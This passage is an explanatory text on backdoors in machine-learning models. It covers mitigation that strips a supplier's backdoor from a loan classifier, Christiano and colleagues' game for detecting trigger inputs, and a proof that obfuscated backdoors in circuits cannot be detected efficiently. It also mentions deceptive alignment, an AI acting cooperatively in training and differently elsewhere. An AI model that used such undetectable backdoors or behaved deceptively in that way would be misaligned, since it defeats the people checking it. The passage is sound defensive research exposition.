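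The weakness is that extrapolation magnifies errors. In the example, an error of 0.001 at each point could change the result by 0.005. For a model that takes n values, the theorem requires the delivered model to be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. This margin is δ/60 for the loan classifier, but about δ/3,000,000 for a photograph with 150,528 values. A second version, which uses some labelled data, reduces the magnification to roughly n^(1/10), or about 3 for the photograph before constants. It assumes the true labels are linear apart from independent random noise.

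Snoogle also keeps a little influence. In the basic version, it can choose where the score falls within the δ margin, which may be enough to get a borderline applicant approved. The second version prevents Snoogle from shifting the average result, but Snoogle can still make the result more variable.

A global mitigator produces an entire clean model and gives a stronger guarantee. The distribution of its output is almost the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivered, so a backdoor has almost no influence on it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct one for functions of yes/no answers, recorded as +1 and −1. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of products of those answers. Their construction requires every weight in the true function to be either zero or at least τ in size.

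Suppose an application has 1,000 answers, and the true rule approves anyone with at least two favourable answers to three particular questions, a, b and c. This rule is the sign of

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc

so τ is 0.5. If the delivered model is wrong on at most 0.17% of inputs, tampering can shift each weight by at most about 0.17. A true weight of ½ stays at 0.33 or above in size, and a zero weight stays at 0.17 or below. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin can therefore find the same four products by querying the model, whatever Snoogle did to it. The bank then discards Snoogle's model and estimates the four weights from its own labelled data.

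Mitigation can be much faster than training from scratch. For rules that depend on about log₂ n of the n answers, a standard learning method takes around n^(log n) steps, which is 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 answers. Researchers conjecture that no method can learn such rules from random examples in polynomial time, but the mitigator runs in polynomial time because it can choose its queries.

### What the bank must assume about the true labels

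Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make no assumption about how the supplier built the model. The model must be accurate, which the bank can check on a modest random sample. The security of their method depends on the true labels being close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial, or a sum of products with no small weights, and on the inputs being spread uniformly over a known region.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the true labels had no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs would not help predict the label of a new input, and querying the model would be no better than collecting more labelled examples.

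These assumptions fit the bank poorly. Income, savings and debt are related, so real applicants are not spread uniformly. The method would query the model about many combinations that no applicant has, and for these the bank has no true labels to check the model's accuracy. If the true score were linear in three inputs, the bank could work it out from four accurately labelled applications in general position and wouldn't need Snoogle. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and list finding broader families of realistic data as a central open problem.

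The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial examples that the clean function itself has, so removing the backdoor doesn't by itself produce a robustness certificate. In the linear case, the bank could get one if it also knew how steep the true function was. Suppose the cleaned score is always within 0.01 of the true one, and the true score changes by at most 11r for an l-infinity edit of size r. If an applicant's cleaned score is −0.10, an edit of size 0.005 can raise it by at most 0.055 + 0.02 = 0.075, so the applicant is still refused. Unlike a verifier's certificate, this one would fail if the bank were wrong about the true labels.

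For the four-product rule, the bank could compute the cleaned model's robustness directly, because it would have the whole formula. The result would be an ordinary certificate for the cleaned model.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can tell, as an input arrives, whether it is triggering a backdoor. They define this as a game:

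1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

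The class is defendable if the defender nearly always wins. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could be symmetric, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win reliably if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender repeatedly relearns the function from small samples labelled by the suspect function and predicts the label of the incoming input each time. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender raises an alarm. For example, linear classifiers with three inputs have a VC dimension of 4. If the attacker may change one input in 10,000, the proof guarantees the defender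 at least about a 99.4% chance of winning.

Cryptographic backdoors change the output on a negligible share of ordinary inputs, so they easily satisfy the condition on ε. The defender's limited computing power protects them from detection. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class has an efficient defender if an efficient algorithm can learn it from random examples. They also prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defender, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In that proof, the attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function and changes its answer at the trigger. The defender can't tell that the answer has changed, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

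Defending can be easier than learning, as decision trees show. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes/no questions to reach an answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 possible end points and the inputs are uniformly random. The chance that a random input goes through 30 or more questions is less than one in a million. If a backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the original and altered trees must together use at least 60 questions on the trigger. The original almost certainly uses fewer than 30, so the altered tree uses more than 30, and the defender can detect the trigger just by counting questions.

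Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it involves examining how the function computes its answer. They are interested in such defences partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively in training and differently elsewhere. Relearning the function might not help against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced it.

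Their positive results don't directly protect the bank from Snoogle's customers, because the game draws its trigger at random, whereas Snoogle designs the backdoor and edits each application to activate it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input, but not the distribution or the true labels.

Even when a defence of this kind works, it does not certify robustness. The defender learns only whether someone changed the function's answer at a particular input. If the original classifier already had an adversarial example there, an attacker could use it without triggering any backdoor, and the defender would have no reason to flag it.
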